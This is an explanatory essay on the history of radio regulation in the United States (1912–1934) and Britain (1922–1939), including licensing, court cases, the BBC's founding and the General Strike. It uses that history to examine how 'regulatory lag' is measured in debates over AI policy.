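# How Long Institutions Took to Regulate Radio and Television, and What That Implies for AI

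## How to count the years from a new medium to its regulation

Broadcasting sends sound or pictures from one transmitter to anyone in range with a receiver. Radio broadcasting reached American homes in the early 1920s and much of Europe soon afterwards, and television became a mass medium around 1950. Governments then had to decide who could run a station, what stations could air and who would enforce the rules. Some of their answers, including the American system of station licences, have lasted about a century. But the Nazi government took over German radio within months of coming to power in 1933, and in 1994 a private station in Rwanda urged its listeners to commit genocide.

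How long lawmakers took to regulate a new medium depends on which events are chosen as the start and the end. For American radio alone, reasonable choices give anything from 7 to 29 years. People now cite this history in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), often as a single number, to claim that lawmakers are late on AI or still have time.

### Why radio stations need licences

Two radio stations on the same frequency garble each other in any receiver that can pick up both. On the AM band, where American radio began, stations must be farther apart at night than during the day to avoid this. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, puts the useful daytime range of even the most powerful AM stations at no more than about 100 miles. After sunset, the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer high in the atmosphere, reflects AM waves back to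 earth hundreds of miles away, so the FCC makes most AM stations cut their power or go silent at night.

Only a limited number of stations can work in one area without interfering with each other, though good engineering can raise that number. Lawyers and engineers call this limit spectrum scarcity. In 1927 the United States had 732 stations trying to use 90 channels, according to the American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946). Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court in *NBC v. United States* (1943), described the months before a regulator arrived: "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." The new regulator kept all but about 150 of the stations running by placing those that shared a channel far apart, setting their power and staggering their hours.

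A broadcast licence is time-limited permission from the state to transmit on a given frequency and at a given power. The Radio Act of 1927, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof" and required applicants to waive any claim to a frequency based on past use. That law limited licences to three years, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. The limit in the U.S. Code's *Licenses* section is now eight years.

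The licence has force because it expires. Every few years the regulator can ask whether a station has served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", the test Congress chose in 1927, and can refuse to renew the licence if it has not. A government can also use this power to silence a critic.

### Starting and stopping the clock

One set of figures comes from a chart The New York Times published in August 2023. VideoAge International, a television trade magazine, reported the chart's American figures as four years for nuclear energy, five for television, 20 for radio and 60 for railroads. The magazine didn't give start or end dates.

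The radio figure is fairly easy to reconstruct. The American Historical Association dates the feasibility of voice broadcasting to 1907, when the inventor Lee De Forest produced his "grid" tube, 20 years before the Radio Act of 1927. (The Federal Judicial Center uses 1906, which would make it 21.) The nuclear figure fits the same method, since physicists achieved the first controlled chain reaction in 1942 and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. If this reconstruction is right, the chart measures the time from a technical success to a statute. Television fits less well because it has no separate act. Inventors were already showing working sets in the 1920s, and American television stations later needed licences under an existing broadcasting law.

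The time a society had to adapt to a new medium should be counted from the medium's *arrival*, meaning the start of regular service to the general public, rather than from its invention. For more than a decade after 1907, voice radio was limited to the military and amateurs, so most people had nothing to adapt to. The usual arrival date for American radio is 2 November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA broadcast that day's national election results. Some radio experts dispute KDKA's claim to be first, and Frankfurter dated the first standard broadcast stations to 1921, so 1920 could be off by a year or so. The matching date for AI chatbots is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, although the research behind it is older.

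*Penetration* is the share of households or people that have or use a technology at a given date. Few Americans owned a receiver on KDKA's first night, for example. Penetration has to be measured separately from the date of arrival, because when a law passes seven years after a medium arrives, the medium may be in a handful of homes or in nearly all of them.

*Regulatory lag* is the number of years from a medium's arrival to one of two events. One is the *first general statute*, the first law that a national legislature writes for the medium as a whole. The other is a *working settlement*, a legal arrangement that decides who may use the medium, on what terms, and who enforces those terms, and that has survived a serious political test. A figure for regulatory lag means little unless the writer states which event it uses.

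The count for American radio could end in 1912, 1927, 1934 or 1949. A 1912 act required a licence to transmit, but Congress had wireless telegraphy in mind, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1923 that the Secretary of Commerce had to license anyone who met the statutory requirements. The Radio Act of 1927 was the first law written for broadcasting. The Communications Act of 1934 moved radio regulation to the FCC. In 1949 the FCC issued a report setting out what became the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover public issues adequately and reflect opposing views, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969).

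| End of the count | Years from 1907 (voice broadcasting feasible) | Years from 1920 (arrival) |
|---|---|---|
| Act of 1912 | 5 | −8 |
| Radio Act of 1927 | 20 | 7 |
| Communications Act of 1934 | 27 | 14 |
| FCC report on balance, 1949 | 42 | 29 |

These figures are differences between calendar years. Counted to the day, the gap between KDKA's broadcast and the Radio Act is just under six years and four months. The 29-year figure is also less certain, because the Supreme Court traced the idea of balance to a 1929 statement by the first regulator, the Federal Radio Commission. Counting that statement as the rule gives nine years.

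Counting statutes also misses the restraints that come from elsewhere. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, argues that Congress seldom writes new laws for new technologies, with nuclear weapons the exception, and that older statutes, agencies, journalists, investors and users do much to restrain them. Early radio partly supports her argument. In 1931 the Supreme Court applied the copyright law of 1909 to a hotel that piped radio programmes into its guests' rooms, and in 1934 a federal judge let a man sue a station over a false statement that he had been in jail. But neither copyright nor defamation law could settle which station used which frequency, so Congress had to act on that problem. The date of the first general statute matters most where older law cannot address the harm.

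### Cultural lag and the dilemma of control

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named the general pattern "cultural lag." He argued that the material side of a culture, such as machines and factories, usually changes before the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to it, so for a time people live under rules that fitted the old conditions. His most detailed example was industrial accidents. In his view, machine industry had made them common enough to need a remedy by sometime between 1850 and 1870, but it took until around 1915 for most American states to adopt compensation laws. Until then, injured workers had to sue their employers and often won little or nothing. He put the lag at about half a century.

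Ogburn started counting when, in his judgement, there were enough accidents to warrant a new kind of law, not at the first steam engine. The same method gives quite different results for radio, depending on when the need for regulation is judged to have begun. Frankfurter wrote that before the First World War there were more than enough frequencies for the stations then in existence, so by Ogburn's method the lag had not yet begun. National radio conferences called for federal regulation between 1922 and 1925, and counting from the first of them to the 1927 Act gives a lag of five years. If the need began only in July 1926, when the Secretary of Commerce gave up trying to control the stations, the lag was under eight months.

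That looseness is the idea's main weakness. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how cultural lag was received, the concept stayed popular from the 1920s through the 1950s even though critics attacked it as subjective. To measure a lag, somebody has to judge when the need for change began and what would have met it. Ogburn admitted that the start and end of the lag were hard to date in another of his examples, American forest conservation. He also allowed that, with enough planning and foresight, institutions might change at the same time as the technology.

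The idea of cultural lag also draws attention to delay and away from harm done quickly, such as the Nazi takeover of German radio. A delay doesn't show that lawmakers were struggling to understand the technology. Truthdig's *Media Refuses to Hold Lawmakers Accountable on AI Regulation* objected to coverage, including the Times article, that blamed slow AI rulemaking on a lack of technical knowledge. European Union legislators were hardly computer scientists either, and they were pressing ahead with an AI law. The objection applies to radio too. The conferences had spelled out the interference problem and the remedy by 1925, but Congress didn't legislate until 1927.

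In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered an explanation for late regulation that does not rely on slow institutions. While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify interfering, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 its design would have been simple to alter, but no one could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other technologies.

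American radio shows the difficulties of regulating both early and late. Congress passed a licensing law in 1912, when legislators knew radio only as telegraphy, and the law gave officials too little power to turn applicants away. By the time Congress passed a new law in 1927, legislators knew what interference did, but they also had hundreds of operating stations to deal with.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) points out that Collingridge also proposed ways around the dilemma, which later writers on responsible innovation have largely neglected. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Congress did something close to the first of these when it regulated radio. In December 1926 it capped new broadcast licences at 90 days until it could pass a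 full law. The 1927 Act then gave the Federal Radio Commission its main powers for one year only, after which most of them were to pass to the Secretary of Commerce. If the arrangement had turned out badly, Congress could have let it lapse. Congress extended the term in 1928 and 1929, and removed the time limit in December 1929.

Croy doubts that keeping decisions correctable works as a general rule. It costs money, and anyone who cannot foresee the harms also cannot tell how much to spend on it. He thinks most technologies sit somewhere between Collingridge's two extremes, at a stage where people can partly predict the effects, and radio in the early 1920s seems to have been in that position. Correctability also creates a political problem, because if a station must ask for permission again every 90 days, the people who grant it gain influence over what it airs.

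### When a settlement counts as working

Passing a statute is only part of regulating a medium. In the Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1927), the new commissioners called their law totally untested and said they had no clear knowledge of how courts might limit it. Four tests distinguish a working settlement from an untested law.

The first is lawful entry. Applicants need published criteria and someone to appeal to if the regulator turns them down. The 1927 Act let them appeal to the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia. The second is that rules on content are known in advance, so that broadcasters can tell what might lose them their licence. These rules can be modest. For example, the 1934 Act required a station that gave airtime to one candidate for office to offer equal opportunities to the others.

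The third test is enforcement, meaning the regulator has used its powers against somebody who resisted. The Federal Radio Commission did so when it refused to renew a church station's licence, and the appeals court upheld the decision in 1932.

The last test, whether regulation survives a change of government or a crisis, is the hardest to pass. Before 1933, Germany had entry rules, controls on political content and officials to enforce them, but the first government that set out to abuse the system took over all of it.

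By these tests American radio reached a working settlement in 1934, 14 years after arrival. A Republican Congress and president had enacted the 1927 law, and in 1934 a Democratic Congress and president replaced its agency but kept its time-limited licences and public interest test. The date would be 1949 for someone who thinks the rules on content were unsettled until the FCC wrote down the duty of balance. The FCC repealed that duty in 1987, as the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* records, but kept licensing. In 2026 it was still telling broadcasters that they keep their licences only to the extent that they serve the public interest.

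## American radio, 1912 to 1934

The American system of radio regulation grew out of a law about ships. U.S. Congress (1912) passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the Titanic sank, and most of the act's nineteen regulations concern wavelengths, distress calls and keeping clear of naval stations. One regulation made it a crime for station workers to reveal a message to anyone except its addressee, a rule that makes little sense for broadcasts meant for everyone in range.

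Under the 1912 act, anyone whose signal crossed a state line needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Transmitting without one risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of the equipment. But the act gave the Secretary no grounds for refusing an American applicant, and Congress seems to have intended this. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the federal appeals court in Washington quoted a House committee report that compared the new licences to the registration of some 25,000 merchant ships. The court also quoted the Attorney General, who had told the Secretary in October 1912 that he had no general power to regulate.

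### The boom and the trade in licences

The Commerce Department created a separate licence category for broadcasting in September 1921, ten months after KDKA's election broadcast. At first it put every station on one wavelength, 360 metres, so stations in the same city had to take turns. Monthly counts reprinted in economist Thomas Hazlett's *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990) show 28 stations at the end of 1921, 60 in February 1922 and 576 that December. Growth paused in 1923, when 249 stations opened and 298 closed, leaving 527, although the American Historical Association puts the number at more than 600.

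Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, had to regulate this new business under the 1912 Act. He called a national radio conference in February 1922 and another in each of the next three years, so that broadcasters could agree on rules he had little power to impose. In a January 1923 magazine article, *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*, he called the situation "simply intolerable". He wanted Congress to open up the wavelengths from 600 to 1,600 metres, which the 1912 Act reserved for the government.

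In 1923 the department spread the stations over about 70 channels. The larger broadcasters, such as the telephone company AT&T and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), got clearer channels and more power. When the channels filled up, the department made stations share hours, then largely stopped acting on new applications. But anyone could still buy an existing station, and the department would license the new owner.

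As a result, broadcasters paid for licences that the government gave away free. The Chicago Tribune paid $50,000 in 1924 for one of the city's forty or so stations. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a licence instead, and in January 1926 the department replied that no channels were left. Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that the federation would have to pay $250,000 to get on the air. In September 1926 AT&T sold its New York station, WEAF, to RCA for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency rather than the equipment.

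By the last conference, in November 1925, the new National Association of Broadcasters had asked Congress for a licensing test of public "convenience and necessity" that would give due weight to existing stations. The conference also voted against extending the broadcast band from 1,500 to 2,000 kilohertz, which would have enlarged it by about half. Hoover wanted regional boards to choose among local applicants, while Washington allotted wavelengths and policed the air. According to *Regulation before Regulation* (Kirkpatrick 2011), broadcasters protested that this would put radio under political control, and the conference ended without endorsing any structure.

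### Two court defeats and the months of interference

Hoover had already lost once in court over licensing. Intercity Radio ran a wireless telegraph business out of New York, and when its licence lapsed in November 1921 Hoover refused to issue another because, he said, he could find no wavelength where it would not interfere with other stations. On 5 February 1923 the D.C. Circuit ruled that he had to issue the licence, and that his discretion was limited to choosing the wavelength likely to cause the least interference.

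Hoover carried on much as before for three more years, and most broadcasters went along with it, but the Zenith Radio Corporation, near Chicago, did not. Its licence allowed it two hours a week, from 10 to midnight on Thursdays, and then only if General Electric's Denver station didn't want the time. In December 1925 Zenith went on the air at other hours and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted. On 16 April 1926 the federal trial court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled against the government in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*. Judge Wilkerson reasoned that Congress had written the regulations itself and had withheld from the Secretary any power to add more. He also could find no standard that Congress had given Hoover for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric.

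Hoover did not appeal the Zenith ruling. He asked the Justice Department for a legal opinion, and on 8 July 1926 the acting Attorney General agreed with the ruling. From then on Hoover had to license every applicant, and stations could choose their own wavelength, power and hours. By December, according to a magazine report that Hazlett quotes, about 75 new stations had gone on the air and about as many had switched wavelengths. Many people heard the resulting interference. The Hoover Presidential Library's *When New Communications Media Reach Maturity* puts the number of receiving sets at more than six million five years after the first conference.

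Towns and cities began regulating radio interference before Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927. In 1923 Atchison, Kansas, where residents had strung some 300 aerials on the electricity poles, made it unlawful to cause unnecessary electrical disturbances in the atmosphere. Chicago set up a municipal radio commission in 1924. Early in 1927 Minneapolis told stations to move their towers outside the city limits, barred local stations from broadcasting simultaneously, and threatened to cut off the electricity of any that refused. Kirkpatrick counts hundreds of localities with ordinances against interference. He argues that radio was already regulated before the 1927 Act, and that federal officials wanted to displace these local rules as well as reduce interference. Later in 1927, in *Whitehurst v. Grimes*, a federal court struck down one city's tax on broadcasters on the ground that all radio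 communication is interstate.

Kirkpatrick argues persuasively that local government had a role, particularly in controlling interference from the leaky transformers and blinking signs that many of the ordinances covered. It is harder to see how a city could have dealt with signals that travelled hundreds of miles after dark, since a council in Minneapolis had no authority over a station in Denver.

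In November 1926, the Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, won temporary protection from interference in an Illinois county court. WGN broadcast at 990 kilocycles (now called kilohertz), and another local station had moved close to that frequency. The newcomer argued that a gap of 40 kilocycles was enough and blamed any remaining interference on listeners' cheap receivers. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, Judge Francis Wilson compared an established wavelength to a trade name familiar to a business's customers and to a landowner's claim on a river. He held that "priority of time creates a superiority in right" and ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away until the final hearing.

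*Oak Leaves* was an interim order from a single trial court, but the radio press welcomed it and other stations filed similar claims. If higher courts had followed it, the stations already on the air would have held something close to a property right in their frequencies that no official could take away.

### The 1927 Act and who lost by it

In December 1926 Congress passed a joint resolution that limited licences to 90 days and made every broadcaster sign away any claim to own a wavelength. President Calvin Coolidge signed the full Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It created the Federal Radio Commission, with five members from five regional zones. In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, David Moss and Michael Fein (2003) point to clauses unrelated to interference. One outlawed monopolising radio communication, and another, aimed at AT&T, barred anyone from owning both radio and wire systems. A third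 denied licences to foreigners and to companies in which foreigners could vote more than a fifth of the stock.

The public interest test gave officials a ground for refusal, which Judge Wilkerson had looked for in the 1912 Act and not found. The commission could use the test to refuse renewals, choose between rival applicants, cut a station's power or hours, and weigh what a station had aired. Wilkerson accepted the change. When the American Bond & Mortgage Company ran station WOK without a licence, he ordered it to stop. Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Strengthen Commission's Position* reported that he found no violation of the owner's property rights under the Fifth Amendment.

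In April 1927 the commission decided against widening the band beyond 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, and it sent stations back to the channels the Commerce Department had given them. In July it declined to renew 83 licences. It explained its reasoning more fully in its third annual report, in 1929. Between two stations with otherwise equal claims, the one with the longer record of continuous service had the better right. Stations existed to serve the public rather than their owners' private interests, but advertising was acceptable because it paid for the programmes. According to Hazlett, in practice the commission favoured good equipment, sound finances, skilled staff and continuous operation.

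A college that broadcast a few lectures a week and sold no advertising did badly on all of those counts. Allison Perlman, a media historian at the University of California, Irvine, told a panel in June 2026 that the commission thought commercial stations served the public best because they sought large audiences, while stations belonging to unions, educational groups or immigrant communities spoke to narrow ones. As a result, she said, the more valuable frequencies went to commercial broadcasters (Broadband Breakfast, *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting*, 2026).

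The frequency reallocation of 1928 widened the gap. Southern members of Congress complained that the Northeast had too many stations, and that year Congress passed the Davis Amendment, which required the commission to share licences equitably among the five zones. The commissioners disliked the rule and often disregarded it. They created powerful "clear channel" stations, each with a frequency largely to itself, and some with 50,000 watts, up from a previous maximum of 5,000. The commission licensed forty such stations, according to *From AM radio to satellite TV*, the Benton Institute's summary of an essay by an FCC attorney. Nearly all the educational stations got part-time slots, and more of them closed in 1928 and 1929.

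Hazlett cites a count of 98 educational stations in 1927, about 13 percent of all stations, and 43 in 1933, about 7 percent. Educational stations fell by more than half, while the percentages imply that the total number of stations fell by about a fifth. The commission is not responsible for the whole decline. The Commerce Department had licensed 151 colleges and universities by the end of 1924, so if the counts are comparable, about a third of these stations had gone before the commission existed.

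The Benton Institute reports a more dramatic contrast, with only 4.3 percent of stations commercial in 1926 and nonprofit broadcasters holding 2 percent of air time by 1934. These figures can't be compared directly because one is a share of stations and the other a share of air time. The institute also says colleges, civic organisations and some unions ran most stations in 1926, which is hard to reconcile with 98 educational stations out of about 750 a year later. The 4.3 percent probably excludes the many stations that newspapers and department stores owned for publicity and that sold little or no air time.

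Congress had seven years to watch all this before it legislated again. In 1933 a committee of administrators advised President Franklin Roosevelt to put communications under a single regulator, and the Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC, with authority over radio, telephones, telegraphs and undersea cables. Hazlett (2014) finds that, for broadcasting, Congress re-enacted the 1927 law in whole.

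### Why Congress chose licences

Officials and judges have usually argued that spectrum scarcity obliges the government to choose who broadcasts. Ronald Coase, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, attacked that reasoning in a 1959 article on the FCC, arguing that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Almost every resource is scarce, he pointed out. Two people cannot use one field as a wheat farm and a car park at the same time, but the law gives someone the right to exclude others, and the price determines who ends up with the field, without a government commission. He thought similar rights would work for frequencies. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes his argument that prices would be especially useful because the would-be users included the police, taxi companies and oil prospectors as well as broadcasters.

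This argument is logically hard to answer. Scarcity means that somebody has to ration frequencies, but it doesn't follow that the government should. Congress eventually agreed in part, and in 1993 it let the FCC auction licences for wireless services other than radio and television (Hazlett, *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*).

Coase was wrong about the history when he believed that nobody had seriously considered using prices. Private title to wavelengths had been suggested in the *American Economic Review* in 1924, and officials had explained the trade in stations to the Senate in early 1926. Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska understood the property option well and wanted to prevent it. He introduced a bill to make broadcasters disclaim any ownership of the air, and he told a hearing in January 1926 that he wanted to force such claims into the open while radio was young.

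Hazlett accepts Coase's economics but rejects his history. He describes the 1927 Act as a bargain in which established stations got free channels and protection from newcomers, and politicians got a lasting say over who could keep a licence. The disorder of 1926 helped both sides because it made a law urgent. Hoover had said he would welcome a test case, and when he lost it he let the ruling stand. That year was also the first since he had begun holding radio conferences that he did not call one, and he refused to organise voluntary cooperation although nearly all the broadcasters urged it. One senator said this "seemed almost like an invitation to the broadcasters to do their worst."

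On this account, *Oak Leaves* triggered the Act by threatening to settle the interference problem without Congress. The dates don't fit well, because Howell's bill came ten months before the ruling. The economist Charlotte Twight has argued, as Moss and Fein note, that Congress was already moving toward a law months earlier. Hoover's inaction can also be explained innocently, since two courts and the Justice Department had told him he lacked the power to act, and he had been asking Congress for it for years. The big broadcasters also didn't get the bill they wanted. RCA and the National Association of Broadcasters backed the version by Representative Wallace White of Maine, which kept licensing under Hoover, but Congress created the independent commission that Senator Clarence Dill of Washington preferred.

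Hazlett's argument is stronger for the period after February 1927. The established stations kept their channels, gained power and faced almost no new competitors, while the colleges that had lobbied for special protection lost out. His best evidence is the refusal to widen the band, since a regulator worried only about crowding would have widened it. But the refusal has another explanation. Listeners could not have tuned their existing sets to the new frequencies, and John (2025), a historian who rejects the capture account, writes that set manufacturers gained from a fixed band because it kept their receivers from going out of date. *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics* looked for evidence against the capture account of this decision, and its abstract warns that historians of the subject may be reading their theory into the record.

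Moss and Fein treat the lawmakers' statements as sincere and find that members of Congress worried less about interference than about a few owners controlling what Americans heard. Hoover told a House committee in 1924 that no single person or group should decide what reached the public. Senator James Couzens of Michigan asked a Commerce official what would stop one buyer from acquiring every station in Chicago. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, somebody could start another, but if it bought the stations, the public would be helpless. On this view, scarcity mattered because radio was politically powerful, and ordinary property rights would have been enough if either condition had been absent.

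This explains the parts of the Act that a bargain with incumbents does not. Station owners had nothing to gain from a ban on foreign ownership, which reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations. Johnson also seems to have meant what he said, since he opposed the House bill as too weak against monopoly.

Congress had feared that a few voices would dominate radio. Two national networks, NBC and CBS, came to do so, yet Congress re-enacted the law in 1934. Hazlett treats this as the decisive test, since by then lawmakers could see what the standard produced. Moss and Fein reply that regulators may have thought bland commercial networks unlikely to abuse their power over the air, but they concede that the FCC never delivered the diversity Congress had wanted. The FCC did later use the standard once to reduce the networks' dominance, when it ordered NBC to sell one of its two networks.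 The Supreme Court upheld the network rules in 1943.

The 1934 vote shows that Congress was willing to tolerate the networks, but the hearings and the ownership clauses are better evidence of what lawmakers feared in 1926. Moss and Fein better explain why Congress refused to let stations own their frequencies, while Hazlett better explains what the commission did with its power. Both explanations are compatible with temporary licences, which keep station owners dependent on the regulator whether it is guarding against a monopoly or doing favours.

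### Six years of drafts and ten months of crisis

Most of the seven years between radio's arrival and the first general statute passed without a crisis.

| Event | Date | Time since KDKA's broadcast of 2 November 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| First national radio conference | February 1922 | 1 year 3 months |
| *Intercity* ruling | 5 February 1923 | 2 years 3 months |
| *Zenith* ruling | 16 April 1926 | 5 years 5 months |
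| Justice Department opinion | 8 July 1926 | 5 years 8 months |
| *Oak Leaves* ruling | November 1926 | 6 years |
| Radio Act | 23 February 1927 | 6 years 3 months |

White had been introducing bills since 1921, and from 1923 onwards three licensing bills passed one chamber and died in the other. Legislators disagreed partly over whether the Secretary of Commerce or an independent commission should hold the licensing power, because it clearly carried great influence. Hoover's improvised system also reduced the pressure to legislate. In his memoirs he remembered members of Congress telling him "it is working well, so why bother?"

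That ended when Zenith wanted more than two hours of airtime a week. Congress passed the statute ten months after the court's decision. It could act that quickly because the competing bills already existed and both contained the public interest test. If Hazlett is right, Hoover, the official who most wanted the law, helped cause the crisis. If Hazlett is wrong, the timing of the crisis depended on when one company decided to break the terms of its licence. The same defect in the 1912 Act had been evident since the *Intercity* ruling three years before the Zenith decision, and probably since the Attorney General's letter of October 1912.

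## British radio, 1922 to 1939

The British government initially had more power over radio than the American government did. Under the Wireless Telegraphy Acts, the first dating from 1904, the Postmaster-General, the minister in charge of the Post Office, controlled who could transmit and on what terms. Hoover had to license every applicant, but the Post Office could bargain with the radio manufacturers who wanted to start broadcasting in 1922. According to Asa Briggs's *The Birth of Broadcasting* (1961), the talks more than once seemed likely to produce two companies. The manufacturers eventually formed a single British Broadcasting Company, which began regular service in November 1922.

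On 1 January 1927 a public body, the British Broadcasting Corporation, took over the company's staff and stations and kept its initials. Britain had reached its lasting arrangement just over four years after radio arrived, while the United States took more than six years to reach the Radio Act.

### From company to corporation

The manufacturers who owned the company wanted to sell receivers. Each listener bought a licence from the Post Office for 10 shillings (half a pound), and 5 shillings of that went to the company. The Postmaster-General told the Commons in April 1923 that holders of the ordinary licence also had to use a set marked "B.B.C." (Hansard, 1923). In return, the Post Office capped the company's dividends at 7.5 percent.

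The rule about marked sets soon caused a deadlock over licences, and many people listened without one. The government appointed a committee under Sir Frederick Sykes, an MP, to review the whole service. The company had a strong legal position and would not accept the committee's report as it stood, so the two sides compromised. Radio Broadcast (1925) reported that in October 1923 the Post Office offered an "interim licence" to people who already had unlicensed sets.

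Witnesses before the Sykes Committee had disagreed about whether one organisation should have a monopoly on broadcasting, but by 1925 hardly anyone objected, largely because of what people in Britain had heard about American radio. A second committee, under the Earl of Crawford, concluded unanimously that the American system was "unsuited to this country". Britain had started broadcasting two years after the United States and could watch the American airwaves become crowded before choosing its own rules. A few Liberal MPs still preferred competition, but Coase (1950) observed that their criticism quickly died away.

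The Crawford Committee's conclusion was never much in doubt. Its first witness was Sir Evelyn Murray, the senior official at the Post Office, who proposed a corporation whose programmes the Postmaster-General would neither supervise nor have to defend in Parliament. John Reith, the company's managing director, wanted much the same. He wrote in his diary in February 1926 that he could have kept the company going if he had argued for it. The committee reported in March. It rejected a board representing interests such as music, education and manufacturing, because the members' loyalties might conflict, and asked for people who would promote only the public interest. Shareholders got back the £71,536 they had put in.

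### The terms of the charter and licence

The government set up the corporation by royal charter, a grant from the Crown, rather than by an Act of Parliament. Sir William Mitchell-Thomson, the Postmaster-General, thought a special Act would make the public see the new body as a creature of Parliament with political connections. He explained the terms to the Commons on 15 November 1926 (Hansard).

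The charter lasted ten years and put five governors, each with a five-year term, in charge of Reith and his staff. Under the arm's-length principle, ministers chose the governors and set the general terms, and the governors took responsibility for the programmes. The first chairman, Lord Clarendon, came straight from a junior ministerial post. His colleagues included a former headmaster, a former Bank of England official and Ethel Snowden, whose husband was a leading Labour politician.

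Listeners paid for the service through licence fees, and the corporation's own licence barred it from taking money for advertisements. The Post Office kept 12.5 percent of the fees to cover the cost of collecting them. It paid the corporation 90 percent of what remained from the first million licences, 80 percent from the second million, 70 percent from the third and 60 percent after that. Mitchell-Thomson expected 2.2 million licences by March 1927. These would bring in £1.1 million, of which the corporation would receive £805,000.

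The government also kept wide powers over the service. Departments could require the corporation to broadcast their announcements. In a national emergency the Postmaster-General could take over the stations, and at any time he could forbid a particular item or a whole subject. Mitchell-Thomson immediately used this last power to bar the corporation from broadcasting its own opinions on public policy, because he thought five governors, however impartial, should not have that much influence over the public. He also banned talks on political, religious and industrial controversy. The International Churchill Society (2013) dates the end of the second ban to March 1928.

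The main safeguard against abuse was publicity. Mitchell-Thomson told MPs that any change in his instructions would become known at once and that they could then attack it. But ministers had less public ways to get what they wanted. Shortly before, in October 1926, Reith had persuaded the new governors to protest that the corporation's share of the fee was too small. Mitchell-Thomson hinted that he might have to find five other governors, and Clarendon gave way.

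### The General Strike

The BBC faced its hardest political test eight months before its charter took effect. In 1926 mine owners demanded pay cuts and locked out more than a million miners, according to The National Archives' *The General Strike*. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) supported the miners by calling a general strike, which lasted from 3 to 12 May. Printers joined it, so most national newspapers could not publish normally and radio became the main source of news. The University of Warwick estimates that one in five households had a licence by the end of that year, and many other people heard the bulletins in shops and public places.

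The government had the legal power to take over the company. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted to use it. He was already running the British Gazette, the government's strike newspaper. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, preferred to leave the BBC a good deal of independence. The Cabinet did not formally decide against a takeover until 11 May, the day before the strike ended.

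Reith opposed a takeover partly on practical grounds. He warned J. C. C. Davidson, who handled official news for the government, that strikers could paralyse the service if they saw it as a government mouthpiece. He also argued that people hostile to the government would become more hostile if they thought ministers controlled the news.

The BBC broadcast five news bulletins a day. They included TUC statements, which the Gazette left out, and quoted union leaders' speeches. They also carried train times and appeals for volunteer constables. On 7 May the BBC's head office told stations to broadcast nothing "calculated to extend the area of the strike". Davidson vetted a daily commentary that BBC staff wrote. Some reports were wrong, including one that the strike had broken down at Salisbury, and the BBC did not broadcast the corrections that local unions sent in.

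Baldwin broadcast from Reith's house on 8 May, and Reith supplied some of his best lines. The next day Viscount Grey, a Liberal, criticised the unions. Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, asked to speak on 10 May and offered to change his script in any way Reith wanted. Reith recommended letting him, but the government refused. No Labour leader spoke until 14 May, after the strike was over.

The Archbishop of Canterbury also wanted to broadcast an appeal for the unions to call off the strike while the government renewed its coal subsidy and the owners withdrew their wage cuts. Baldwin said he would not forbid it but would rather it didn't happen. Davidson warned that it would give Churchill the excuse he wanted to take over the BBC, so Reith turned the Archbishop down and said the decision was his own. The BBC broadcast the appeal on 11 May, the day after David Lloyd George, the former Liberal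 prime minister, asked about it in the Commons.

After the strike, Reith told his staff that the government had refused a Labour speaker because the strike "had been declared illegal". But the High Court did not rule the strike illegal until 11 May, after Reith had put off two Labour MPs on 8 May and the government had rejected MacDonald on 10 May. Sir John Simon, a prominent Liberal lawyer, had called the strike illegal in the Commons on 6 May, but that was only his opinion. Lawyers later disputed the High Court's ruling too.

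Historians disagree about how fair the BBC was. Briggs read all the bulletins and found them usually accurate and free of fabrication, although they left out a lot and helped the government. The University of Warwick's account describes the broadcasts as heavily skewed against the strike. Lindsay (2026), a blogger much more hostile to the BBC, quotes Reith writing in his diary that the government "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial". These judgements are partly compatible, since a bulletin can be accurate line by line and still favour one side by what it leaves out. Listeners sent 3,696 letters of appreciation and 176 critical ones, but people who write to a broadcaster aren't a representative sample of its audience.

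The strike probably also influenced the ban on the corporation's own opinions. The BBC continued its commentaries after 12 May, and while the miners were still out it began to press for a settlement. Mitchell-Thomson protested on 24 May and insisted that either he or Davidson approve each script. The last commentary was broadcast on 2 June, on the uncontroversial subject of oil fuel.

### Excluded speakers and the Ullswater review

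The number of radio licences in Britain rose from 2,178,259 on 1 January 1927 to 9,082,666 on 1 September 1939 (Briggs, *The Golden Age of Wireless*, 1965). As the audience grew, politicians argued more about who should be allowed to speak to it.

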